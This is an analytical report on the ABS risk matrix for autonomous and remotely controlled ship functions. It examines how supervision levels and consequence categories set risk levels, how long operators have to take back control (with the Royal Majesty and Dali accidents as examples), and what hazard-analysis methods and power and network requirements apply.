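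share caught = a + (1 − a) × c

In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, c was 60% for checks every five minutes and 2.5% for checks every two hours. If alarms catch 90% of failures, an operator who only waits for alarms catches 90%, one who also checks every two hours catches 90.25%, and one who also checks every five minutes catches 96%. If alarms catch only half of the failures, perhaps because many of them are bad decisions that don't set off an alarm, the figures are 50%, 51.25% and 80%.

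Treating periodic checks and alarms alike is reasonable when the checks are far apart, but it undervalues frequent checks. A company that replaces five-minute checks with an alarm keeps the medium level, even though the operator may miss more than twice as many failures. ABS could separate the two cases by setting a maximum interval for periodic supervision.

### Remote operators and onboard presence

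Adding a remote operator to an onboard one never changes the level. Suppose an officer checks the collision-avoidance function once an hour and the company also pays someone ashore to watch it continuously. The second person covers the time between the officer's checks, but the function stays at medium, so the matrix gives the company no reason to pay for the extra watch.

ABS does not explain this. It may not want to give credit for a person who depends on a communication link, since the link could fail along with the function. A second operator can also cause confusion over who should act. These reasons justify caution about remote supervision but do not show that it adds nothing.

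For Category III functions, the ABS matrix also gives more weight to being on board than to continuous monitoring. It assigns a medium risk level when an officer on board looks at the system only when an alarm sounds, and a high level when a remote operator watches it continuously. The remote operator is more likely to notice a bad decision that triggers no alarm, but only the officer can act if the communication link fails. ABS's ranking makes sense if losing the link is the greater danger, or if a person on the ship can do much more to recover control, for example by steering from the steering gear room. For Category II functions, ABS assigns both arrangements a medium level.

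The value of a remote watch also depends on how many ships the operator supervises. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a controlled study in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels. If one person watches the ballast functions of three ships, each function is medium risk if ABS accepts the watch as continuous and high risk if it does not.

### The cell where autonomous and remote control functions differ

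The matrices for autonomous and remote control functions have 36 combinations of supervision and consequence in common, and their risk levels differ in only one. The exception is a Category I function that a remote operator supervises continuously, with nobody on board assigned to it. The risk is medium if the function is autonomous and low if it is a remote control function.

ABS gives no reason for the difference. One possible explanation is that a person chooses each action in remote control, so with continuous attention somebody has considered everything the function does. An autonomous function can do something nobody chose. But this reasoning would also apply to Category II functions with the same continuous attention, and ABS rates both types as medium risk in that case.

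Under the ABS matrix, an autonomous function with no supervisor on board can never be rated low risk, however harmless it is. For example, a Category I maintenance planner is low risk if the ship's engineers check it from time to time. It is medium risk if a team in the company's office watches it continuously, although a Category I failure by definition "will not" lead to danger and nobody would need to regain control quickly. ABS may be guarding against applicants who wrongly put functions in Category I, but it does not say so.

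### Whether supervision should make a Category III function low

With continuous onboard supervision, collision avoidance gets the lowest risk level, even though its failure could immediately endanger the ship. There is a good case for allowing this. ABS defines risk as frequency multiplied by consequence, and an attentive officer makes a failure less likely to cause harm. On a conventional ship, an officer already keeps watch and avoids other traffic without this function. If the officer still does that job in full, a failure leaves the ship about as safe as it would have been without the function.

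The lower level also gives companies a reason to watch closely. If ABS set a minimum of medium for Category III functions, a company would have to meet the same requirements whether its officer watched continuously or checked every two hours, and it might choose the checks because they are cheaper. New functions usually go through trials with people on board, and heavy requirements at that stage could discourage these trials, which produce evidence about how the functions behave. Even at a low level, the operator must be able to regain control at all times, and the risk assessment must show that the ship will not become uncontrollable.

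One objection is that supervision prevents harm only if the operator can take over before the response deadline. If the function fails when the two ships in the head-on example are half a nautical mile apart, one minute remains, and a large ship may use most of it turning. An officer who needs a minute to understand the situation and take the controls will be too late, however closely they were watching. ABS gives the largest reduction, from high to low, to Category III functions, whose failure could be dangerous immediately and so may leave the operator the least time.

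The other objection is that the credit for supervision can undermine itself. Let f be how often the function fails and m the share of failures that the operator does not correct in time. The rate of harmful failures is f × m. Continuous supervision reduces m, but the low level also brings lighter verification, which may leave more faults in the software and so increase f. A low-level function under continuous supervision is no more dangerous than a medium-level one under periodic supervision as long as

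f(low) / f(medium) ≤ m(periodic) / m(continuous)

If, for example, an operator who monitors periodically misses 25% of failures and one who monitors continuously misses 5%, the ratio on the right is 5, and the credit is safe unless the lighter checks let through more than five times as many failures. ABS estimates neither ratio. The ratio on the right depends on how well people supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention, and the evidence on that is mixed at best.

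ABS's own advisory on autonomous functionality also weakens the case, because it describes people overseeing a fully autonomous function as "out of the loop" but able to intervene. An officer supervising in this way is not doing the same job as one navigating the ship, so the comparison with a conventional watch holds only if the officer stays engaged.

A low level seems justified for a Category III function if the officer still does the navigational work and failures usually leave several minutes to act. It is much harder to justify if the officer only watches a screen in heavy traffic. ABS gives both situations the same code, OP1, so the reviewer has to use the concept of operations to tell them apart.

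### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Risk matrices, most of which plot frequency against severity, are common in many industries and have attracted sustained criticism. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also argued that the ratings are a poor basis for deciding where to focus risk reduction.

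ABS's matrix uses supervision where Cox's matrices use frequency. Supervision is a rough substitute for the chance that a failure goes uncorrected, so his criticisms partly apply. Neither the matrix nor its two inputs account for failure rates or the number of people at risk. As a result, two functions with the same level can differ widely in risk, a problem Cox called "range compression". For example, collision avoidance would be Category III on both a crowded ferry and a small cargo ship with a crew of ten, and with periodic onboard supervision both would be rated medium risk.

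Cox showed that a risk matrix does worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above it and high if both are. If every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low, and their risk (frequency times severity) is between 0.125 and about 0.14. All the others are rated medium, and their risk is below 0.125, so every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low.

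Something similar could happen on ships. A sensible company will supervise its most dangerous functions most closely, so high consequence and close supervision will tend to go together. Whether this makes the levels misleading depends on how much close supervision reduces the risk.

The matrix contains one clear reversal. Collision avoidance is low risk when an officer watches it continuously, but a maintenance planner is medium risk when a shore office watches it continuously, even though the first could cause a collision and the second by definition cannot cause danger. Supervision cannot reduce the risk of collision avoidance below that of a function that poses no danger, so if the levels are meant to measure risk, at least one of these ratings is wrong. The levels make more sense as a decision about which rules apply to each arrangement, with remote supervision in itself a reason for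 extra checks.

Cox also pointed out that people have to interpret the categories, so different users can rate the same hazard differently. David Ball and John Watt tested this in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), where people rated the hazards of leisure activities and travel. The ratings varied widely, and much of the variation remained after the raters had time to reflect and learn. ABS's coarse matrix partly protects against this because two reviewers can disagree about Category II or III and still arrive at the same level, as in the ballast example. A finer matrix would separate risks better but would also make the level more sensitive to the reviewer's judgement.

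ABS's matrix also meets one of Cox's design rules, that no cell with the top rating should share an edge with a cell with the bottom rating. In the table above, a small change in category or supervision can move a function from low to medium or from medium to high, but not directly from low to high.

Others have tried to improve risk matrices instead of giving them up. E. S. Levine (2012) proposed logarithmic scales, in which each category covers a fixed multiple of the one below, to separate hazards better when risks vary enormously. Nijs Jan Duijm (2015) recommended ways to design and use matrices, and suggested a diagram with continuous scales as an alternative in some situations. ABS could not easily adopt either idea, since neither of its inputs is a number.

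Adding a frequency scale would require failure rates, which are not available for new software. When DNV, another classification society, developed a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), it left probability out of its definition of risk because software-driven failures are hard to predict. The tool still had to separate higher risks from lower ones, and EMSA reports that it needed adjusting after tests to do this better.

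Applicants may use a second matrix of their own in the separate risk assessment. ABS requires a plan for this assessment, and the plan should include the applicant's proposed "risk acceptance criteria or risk matrix". The second matrix can have a frequency scale, and if it does, Cox's findings apply to it directly. If a function at the low level turns out in the assessment to have a serious hazard, the applicant would have to reduce the hazard, but the function's level need not change.

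### How the matrix has changed since 2021

The scheme began as an optional document, ABS's *Guide for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions*, dated 1 July 2021. In its announcement, ABS (2021) said that tug projects in Europe, Asia and the Americas had informed the Guide. The Guide already took what ABS called "a risk-based approach" to setting requirements.

It is less clear how ABS assigned risk levels in 2021. ABS's *Autonomous and Remote-Control Functions* (2021) shows that the notation for autonomous functions already included the supervision level. In the foreword to the August 2022 edition, ABS described a revised method that bases the risk level on supervision and consequence. ABS does not describe the earlier method. The wording suggests that it did not combine the two grades in the same way, but it may have used one of them, both or something else.

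The ABS matrix has the same risk level in every cell in the October 2024 edition as in the August 2022 one, but ABS changed some of the rules that determine what the supervision levels mean. In 2022, ABS required someone to be at the operator station of an autonomous function constantly. In 2024, it limited this to "designated periods of operation". It also added onboard as-needed supervision (OP3) to the levels it lists as typical of semi-autonomous functions. A function can therefore have the same supervision code and risk level under both editions, even though its operator station is staffed for less time under the later one.

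The latest edition of the Requirements appears to date from October 2024. In September 2026, ABS's *Autonomy* web page offered the Requirements for download without naming an edition, and in an interview published by Naftika Chronika in May 2026, ABS still pointed to them as its guidance on autonomous functions. The matrix therefore predates IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code is not mandatory and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

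## How quickly people can take back control of a ship

The low risk level that ABS gives to continuously supervised collision avoidance makes sense only if the person watching can act before a failure does harm. That depends on how long the ship stays out of danger and how long the person needs to get ready. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, have proposed using both times to describe how autonomous a ship is.

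### The response deadline

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, define the response deadline, T_DL, as the minimum time for which the automation can keep a process safe in a given situation. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, understand what is happening and be ready to act. An operator can safely leave the controls only if

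T_DL > T_MR

The shortest time available for an operator to take control must exceed the longest time the operator may need to respond, so the average response time is not enough to show that a ship is safe. If an officer usually responds in one minute but sometimes takes six, the ship has to stay safe without intervention for more than six minutes.

The SINTEF researchers sort human control into four degrees by the length of the response time.

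| Degree of human control | Maximum response time | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Close to zero | Operator at the controls |
| Discontinuous | More than about 1 minute | Operator awake but busy with another task |
| Available | More than about 20 minutes | Crew asleep and needing to get to the controls |
| None | No limit | No operator |

The figures are rough and depend on the ship's procedures. OP3, ABS's code for as-needed supervision on board, could cover both middle rows, depending on when ABS requires someone to be at the operator station. An officer who needs 20 minutes to take control can respond in time to far fewer emergencies than one who needs one minute.

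Some automation can calculate when the operator will have to take control and alert them early enough to do so. Other systems can hold the ship safely for a while but cannot calculate for how long, so the operator has to judge when it is safe to walk away. As-needed supervision only works well with the first kind, because an operator who is elsewhere depends on a timely warning.

Each function on a ship has its own deadline for a person to take control, and the operator has to meet the shortest one. If the machinery function can run safely for 30 minutes without help and the collision-avoidance function for two, the operator has two minutes. ABS grades each function separately, so none of its risk levels include this combined deadline. When two alarms sound together, the operator also has to deal with one problem while time runs out on the other.

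Rødseth and colleagues describe what should happen if the operator is late to respond. When traffic becomes too dense, the automatic controller alerts the operator to intervene and goes on steering while it waits. If the operator has not intervened by the deadline, the ship enters a "minimum risk condition", their term for a fallback state, such as being stopped and holding position. They avoid calling this condition safe, because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may still be in danger. A large ship also takes several minutes to stop, so designers have to make the fallback start early enough to work.

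All of this assumes that the automation detects when an operator needs to take over. A function that misinterprets a tow, as in the tug-and-barge example, will not alert anyone. The time limit then starts when the function makes the mistake, and the operator has to both notice and correct it in that time.

### Working out the time left

Suppose two ships are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots. They will meet in 2 / 20 of an hour, or six minutes, but the operator does not have all six. Assume that the ship needs three minutes to turn far enough to pass clear, that the system takes 30 seconds to recognise the problem and sound an alarm, and that the link to an operator ashore adds 10 seconds in total for the picture to arrive and the command to return. Then

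time left = 6 min − 3 min − 30 s − 10 s = 2 min 20 s

An operator who has 140 seconds to take over will have 80 seconds to spare if the takeover takes one minute, but will be 40 seconds too late if it takes three.

Small changes in the situation can greatly reduce the time an operator has to take control. If the system raises the alarm for a ship at 1.5 miles instead of 2, the operator has 50 seconds. If the ships are 2 miles apart but closing at 30 knots, the operator has 20 seconds. The time can also shrink suddenly if the other ship changes course, and Rødseth and colleagues point out that automation generally cannot predict what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation.

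Periodic checks catch fewer failures in time when the ship needs time to turn. In the earlier head-on example, checks every five minutes caught 60% of silent failures because the operator could use all four minutes before the collision. If the turn takes three of those minutes, the operator has only one left, and the same checks catch none of the failures in time.

A designer can also run the calculation backwards, to find how far away the other ship must be when the system first detects a problem. For an operator on board there is no link delay, so with the same closing speed of 20 knots

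distance = closing speed × (response time + 3 min 30 s)

| Operator's response time | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 nautical miles |
| 3 minutes | 2.2 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 4.5 nautical miles |
| 20 minutes | 7.8 nautical miles |

Earlier warnings require a system to predict further ahead, so it will more often alert the operator to ships that would have passed clear anyway. An operator who has answered many needless alarms may respond more slowly to a real one.

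### Captains called to the bridge

Ships already have a routine that resembles a takeover. When the officer on watch faces a difficult situation, they call the captain, who must take charge quickly while knowing little about the problem. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, published by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues in September 2025, reports a survey of 47 master mariners about such calls. It treats the ship as an autonomous system from the captain's point of view, since the ship runs without the captain until somebody asks for help.

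On average, the captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

The survey also asked captains about the most stressful call they could remember. Those who answered recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available, a margin of five minutes. That margin disappears if the comparison uses the longest response, as T_MR requires, because the longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes. This does not show that any captain arrived too late, since the 10-minute estimate and the average time available do not come from the same emergency.

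The captains rated the officer's briefing as effective in 27 of the 37 most stressful cases, and the bridge's messages and alarms as effective in only 18. An operator who takes over from a machine would at first have only the machine's information, so three minutes may be too short an estimate for an autonomous ship. But it may be too long for a remote operator, who would probably sit next to the controls instead of having to climb several decks to reach them.

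The survey is weak evidence about exact times, as Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge. The captains relied on memory, and the 47 surveyed are a tiny share of the world's captains. But they described real emergencies, which simulator studies cannot offer.

### Simulator experiments

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the more carefully controlled experiments, run at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The 32 participants, some navigators and others video game players, supervised simulated ships and had to step in when something went wrong. According to the experiment's dataset, the ships were autonomous ferries and the participants worked as if from a control centre on land.

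Each participant intervened twice. In a "handover", the automation detected the critical event and passed control to the participant. In the "takeover" that followed, the participant had to detect the event and take control without being asked. The researchers varied five conditions:

| Condition | Settings compared | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better overall |
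| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although monitoring time affected boredom |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to respond | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |

The time limits were short. Two ships closing at 20 knots cover only about 200 metres in 20 seconds and about 600 metres in 60, so the results apply best to ferries in confined waters. Given the takeover times expected on inland vessels, a 20-second limit also leaves little or no time for an operator who is slow to respond. The improvement with 60 seconds is evidence that an earlier alarm helps, but it is unknown how much more an operator would gain from several minutes.

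The drop in performance with three ships matters because companies have a reason to give each operator several ships, to spread the operator's cost. Man and Persson, who examined future shore control centres for electric ferries, expect that operators may have to supervise several vessels at once.

The order of the two interventions limits what the experiment can show about silent failures. Every participant did the takeover after the handover, so they had already practised and had good reason to expect another event. This would tend to make the takeover look easier than it would be for an operator who had seen nothing unusual for weeks.

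Other studies have been smaller. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, an earlier simulator study, had six participants monitor and control simulated unmanned cargo ships from shore. It concludes that people may still have trouble with a system even when its designers assume that every component is reliable, partly because of the limits of human perception. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, has since built a more elaborate setting in which 12 naval professionals operated a simulated frigate and four uncrewed vessels over two days, with unexpected events. The group had to coordinate between several locations by headset, which adds delays that would not occur in a test of one person at one console.

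### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In all these cases, somebody or something prompted the operator or gave them reason to expect trouble. The grounding of the passenger ship Royal Majesty is the best-documented case in which people noticed no prompt. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

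The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston under an autopilot that followed a programmed track using GPS positions. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose enough for the receiver to lose its satellite data. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading. It gave a one-second series of chirps, and the letters "SOL" and "DR" appeared on a small display. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The wind and sea gradually pushed the ship to the west-southwest, while the map on the radar screen still showed it on its track.

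The bridge had an alarm for bad position data that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoned estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions matched and the alarm did not sound. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero metres instead of the usual three. At the usual setting, it might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

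The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so the plot agreed with the faulty display. A separate radio navigation receiver, which used signals from land stations, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. The second officer then told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported a yellow light, several red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did not act on them.

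By the NTSB's count, the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours. Comparing T_DL with T_MR would not have revealed a problem, because the officers had more than a day to correct the course and needed only minutes to do it. They ran out of time because they never realised that they needed to act. For a silent failure, the response time therefore has to include the time to notice it:

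total response time = time to notice + time to understand and take over

An experiment that starts its clock at the alarm measures only the last part.

The NTSB attributed some of the officers' behaviour to the automation. An officer who once gathered information to steer the ship was now "out of the control loop" and watched equipment do the work. The investigators cited research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, and noted that the autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might stop monitoring it. The GPS had also worked well for three and a half years, so the officers may have thought they did not need to check it against other sources. They had come to rely on the backup alarm as their main warning, a habit known in aviation research as primary/backup inversion.

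The NTSB also blamed the accident on the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. The grounding is one case from 1995, and the autopilot would count as automatic rather than autonomous under ABS's definitions. Even so, officers stood watch on the bridge throughout the voyage, much as they would under continuous onboard supervision (ABS's OP1). *On Your Watch*, an analysis of automation on ships' bridges, links the grounding to several air crashes in which people got further and further from where they thought they were without anyone noticing.

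### Continuous supervision as a safeguard

ABS's 2026 white paper *Beyond Technology Readiness* warns that people who monitor continuously can have too little to think about, become bored and less vigilant, and react more slowly. It also warns that relying too much on automation can weaken critical thinking and the ability to intervene. Functions under this kind of continuous monitoring receive the low level in ABS's risk matrix.

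There are still good reasons to prefer continuous supervision. An operator at the controls does not have to wake up, walk to the bridge or wait for the next scheduled check, and may already know where nearby ships are. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, half an hour of passive monitoring did little harm to performance. The evidence supports giving credit for continuous supervision when the operator is engaged and has time to act, but not assuming that an operator is engaged because they are present.

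A more reliable function can make it harder for an operator to take back control. Suppose a function fails ten times a year and its operator misses 5% of the failures, which causes one harmful failure every two years on average. If better software cuts the failures to two a year, but the operator gets used to it and misses 25% of them, the ship still has one harmful failure every two years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how steeply attention falls as ships' systems improve, but the example shows why an owner can't assume that harmful failures will fall in proportion to the function's failures.

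Porathe (2023) raises a longer-term version of this concern in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*. A person who oversees several highly automated ships will seldom have to intervene and so may gradually lose navigational skill and a feel for how a ship behaves. Such an operator could handle a ship badly even when fully alert.

On the Royal Majesty, the hourly plot kept the officers busy but could not reveal the error, because it used the same source as the autopilot. Comparing the position with the other receiver's could have revealed it. ABS could therefore ask applicants who claim continuous supervision to say what the operator will check, how often, and against which independent source of information. The same applies to alarms, because an alarm that shares its inputs with the function it monitors can fail along with it.

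Adding alarms does not solve the problem by itself. ABS's white paper describes the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost propulsion in a storm in 2019 and nearly ran aground. Its crew faced so many alarms that they struggled to respond effectively. An operator in that position still needs time to find out which alarm matters, so counting from the first alarm as if the operator already understood what was wrong will underestimate the time needed to respond.

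### What the studies cannot establish

A response deadline is a question about the slowest operators, and small studies say least about those. Suppose that n people each attempt one takeover and all of them succeed in time. The true rate of late takeovers could still be above zero, and the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n for large n

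If all six participants in a study take over in time, the true rate of late takeovers could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. With 32 participants, the limit falls to about 9%. To show that fewer than one takeover in a hundred comes too late, a researcher would need about 300 participants, all of them successful, and would have to repeat the test for each situation that differs in an important way. The Norwegian experiment was designed to compare conditions, not to estimate this rate. It varied five conditions with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. It therefore gives better evidence about the effect of each condition than about any particular combination, such as three ships without decision support.

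A different problem with simulators is that participants expect something to happen and know that a slow response endangers nobody. Captains in the Polish survey who had received emergency calls reported about 11 over their careers, whereas participants in the Norwegian experiment faced two critical events in one session. Thirty minutes of monitoring is also shorter than the four-hour watches on the Royal Majesty, and far shorter than the years of reliable service that led its officers to trust the GPS. If attention fades over months, a half-hour session will not detect it.

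Study participants may respond faster than real operators would because they expect an event, but they may also perform worse than trained operators because they are new to the equipment. None of the studies timed takeovers on a ship in commercial service. The ore-carrier study with Polaris Shipping may help, since it will use crew response times from real operations.

### Human readiness levels

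ABS's white paper also recommends using human readiness levels, which could help gather better evidence. This nine-point scale, from the US standard ANSI/HFES 400, rates how well prepared a technology is for the people who will use it. It complements the technology readiness levels that NASA developed in the 1970s, which describe how mature the equipment is. ABS announced the white paper on 13 April 2026 as guidance for owners and vendors.

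The lowest levels cover basic analysis of the tasks and what people need to perform them. At level 4, developers start testing the system with people, using simple mock-ups, and at level 5 they use more realistic prototypes. Level 6 calls for high-fidelity tests of a nearly finished system, and the suggested measurements include timing, error rates and how well operators understand the situation. At level 7, real users work with the full system in its operational environment. Level 8 covers final approval and procedures, and level 9 covers monitoring in service.

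For a collision-avoidance function, a level 6 test could measure takeover times directly. The testers would make the function fail at moments the operators could not predict, sometimes with an alarm and sometimes without, and record when each operator noticed, when they took control and when the ship was clear. They would then compare the slowest times with the deadline in each situation that the concept of operations allows. Before a prototype exists, designers can use the human performance models that ABS lists to estimate how long an operator needs for each step on a control panel. These estimates suit routine actions better than responses to a surprise at night, so they are more useful for finding slow designs than for proving that a design is fast enough.

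The scale does not yet provide a standard test. ABS says no single validated method exists for measuring human readiness at every stage, and the industry still has to work out who should be responsible for it. A level describes the kind of evidence developers have collected and sets no maximum takeover time, so a system could reach level 6 with carefully measured takeovers that are too slow for a busy channel.

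ABS suggests that societies and owners could require evidence about human performance before each stage of approval and link classes of autonomy to how mature the operator's role is. In the risk matrix, this might mean giving the low level to a continuously supervised Category III function only after timed tests showed that operators could meet its deadline. The current Requirements, from 2024, contain no such condition.

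## Failures in power, communications and other connected systems

An operator who responds before the deadline still needs a working rudder and engine and, when working from shore, a link to the ship. ABS's risk matrix has no axis for failures in these connected systems. Two collision-avoidance functions with the same consequence category and the same watch therefore get the same level, even if a single loose wire could black out one ship and the other has backups for all of these systems.

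Of these systems, only the communication link affects a function's risk level, and only indirectly, because the matrix rates functions higher when nobody on board supervises them. The level determines how much spare power and network capacity ABS requires, but having more than the minimum doesn't lower the level.

### The test in the risk assessment

The separate ABS risk assessment does cover connected systems. It has to show that the ship will not end up in an "uncontrollable situation" after any of four kinds of event, which a collision-avoidance function can illustrate:

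- the function fails, for example because its computer crashes in the middle of a turn;
- the function disturbs the rest of the ship, for example by ordering so many engine changes that the generators overload;
- something else affects the function, such as a compass that sends it wrong headings;
- a foreseeable hazard occurs, such as an engine-room fire.

The applicant must also assess how a failure of the remote operator's station would affect the ship and its surroundings. ABS sets no time limit for such a failure. Losing steering for one minute hardly affects control of a ship in the open ocean, but it can matter a great deal in a harbour channel.

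### Four minutes aboard the Dali

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power in a channel in Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six road workers on it. The Dali was a conventional ship with 21 crew and two pilots on board, so the accident is evidence about power and steering rather than about autonomous software.

NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the accident to one signal wire. A label band around the wire had kept it from going fully into its connector. When the wire lost contact, a breaker opened and cut off the transformer that fed the low-voltage switchboard. The generators kept running, but the lights, steering pumps and engine cooling pumps stopped.

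| Time since first blackout | Event | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Low-voltage power fails, with the ship moving at 8.9 knots about 975 metres from the bridge | 4 min 9 s |
| 8 s | Main engine shuts down | 4 min 1 s |
| 58 s | Electrician restores low-voltage power by hand, and two steering pumps have power again | 3 min 11 s |
| 1 min 10 s | Emergency generator connects | 2 min 59 s |
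| 2 min 4 s | Second blackout begins | 2 min 5 s |
| 2 min 36 s | Electrician restores low-voltage power again | 1 min 33 s |
| 4 min 9 s | Ship strikes the bridge at 6.4 knots | 0 |

The safety system shut down the main engine when the cooling water lost pressure. Someone on the bridge could have cancelled the shutdown within six seconds of the alarm, but the blackout had set off many other alarms, and the NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect anyone to do so. The ship's second transformer would have taken over about 10 seconds after the blackout if the crew had set its breakers to automatic, but that would still have been too late to keep the engine running.

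The first blackout led to the second. The crew had been feeding fuel to the two running generators with a flushing pump, which is meant for clearing fuel out of pipes during maintenance. This pump does not restart by itself after a power cut, so the generators ran short of fuel and the power management system disconnected them.

The NTSB judged the engineers' response to the first blackout timely. The officers had their rudder back with more than three minutes left, but a rudder has much less effect when no propeller is pushing water past it, and the engine never restarted. The previous section's comparison of response deadline and response time assumes that the controls work once the operator reaches them. On the Dali, the people were in place throughout, but they had no rudder for the first 58 seconds. During that time, the senior pilot asked whether the ship still had steering, and the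 second mate and the helmsman said it did, although none of the steering pumps had power.

The deadline also passed well before the collision. At 2 minutes 7 seconds before impact, the senior pilot ordered the anchor dropped. The investigators concluded that even an immediate drop would probably not have slowed or turned the ship enough.

### Searching for failures part by part

A common method for analysing connected systems is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and work out what the failure would do and what would take over. For the Dali, part of the list might have looked like this:

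| Part | Failure | Effect | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal wire | Loses contact | Low-voltage blackout | Second transformer, which the crew connects by hand |
| Cooling pumps | Lose power | Main engine shuts down | Nothing, unless the bridge cancels the shutdown in time |
| Flushing pump | Stays off after a power cut | Running generators lose fuel pressure | Standby generator |

The main weakness of an FMEA is that it usually covers failures one at a time. An engineer might accept both the first and third rows because each shows a backup, but on the Dali, the failure in the first row caused the failure in the third.

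The list also covers only what the analysts know about. The Dali's crew had used the flushing pump in this way for at least seven months, and the managers ashore did not know, although they were in touch with the ship at least daily. An analyst working from the drawings would have listed the proper fuel pumps, which restart automatically, and found no problem. ABS's requirement that owners assess changes in advance would not catch a workaround that nobody reports.

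### Searching for unsafe commands

The developers of the Japanese navigation framework used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines commands instead of parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them, and then the commands that could create those hazards. They test each command against standard prompts, which appear in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). The table applies these prompts to one command, the handover of control from an autonomous function to its operator.

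| Prompt | Example of an unsafe handover |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The function loses its radar picture and goes on steering |
| Given when not needed | Control passes to the operator halfway through a turn that was going well |
| Too early or too late | The alert sounds after the response deadline |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The function stops steering before the operator's controls are live |
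| Wrong type or value | Control passes to a shore station whose link is down |

Several of these failures could happen with every component in working order. On the Dali, for example, the safety system shut down the engine as designed to protect it from overheating, at a moment when losing propulsion was a greater danger than damaging the engine. An FMEA would probably count the shutdown as a safeguard. The arrangement met classification standards when the Dali was built, but the NTSB concluded that it endangered the ship.

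The 2025 review calls STPA one of the most promising tools for autonomous ships because it does not need a large record of past accidents. In *A systemic hazard analysis and management process for the concept design phase*, Valdez Banda, Kannos and colleagues proposed a process for autonomous vessels that draws on STPA, and applied it to two ferries. They argue that hazard analysis should begin in the earliest design phase because there is so little experience with such ships. The process produces a set of safety controls for the vessel's first safety management strategy. According to Kannos and Valdez Banda (2019), this analysis takes place before anyone has planned the structure, materials or components, when an FMEA would have few parts to list.

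*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applied a security version of STPA to a ship's systems. The losses it considered included harm to people on board and damage to the ship, and the hazards included uncontrolled manoeuvring. It found that a command that sets a ballast tank to the wrong level could unbalance the ship and even sink it. Either a faulty component or an attacker who altered the values in the command could cause this. An FMEA that covered only a stopped ballast pump would miss both causes.

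STPA does not estimate how likely unsafe commands are, so an applicant who uses it still needs some way to decide which ones deserve the most effort. For a function with many connections, it makes sense to use FMEA for the power supply and network, and STPA for the commands that pass between the machine, the operator and the ship.

### Power, network and voice requirements at each level

ABS also sets minimum safeguards that do not depend on what the risk assessment finds. They rise with the function's risk level.

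| Connected system | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the function's control, monitoring and alarm systems | Ordinary class rules | Two feeders from different sections of the switchboard, or one feeder and a battery supply | As medium, with a display of each supply's status; for manoeuvring functions, one feeder comes from the emergency switchboard |
| Network on the ship | Detects and recovers corrupted data; delay short enough for the function | Also keeps critical tasks going after a single failure or during patchy communication, and detects its own faults | As medium |
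| Link to a remote operator | As for the ship's network | As for the ship's network, with protected data and command paths in both directions | As medium |
| Voice contact, if an autonomous function needs it | No set number of channels | Two channels | Two channels |

A feeder is a supply line from a switchboard. At the medium and high levels, the system has to switch from one supply to the other automatically and sound an alarm at the operator's station when it does.

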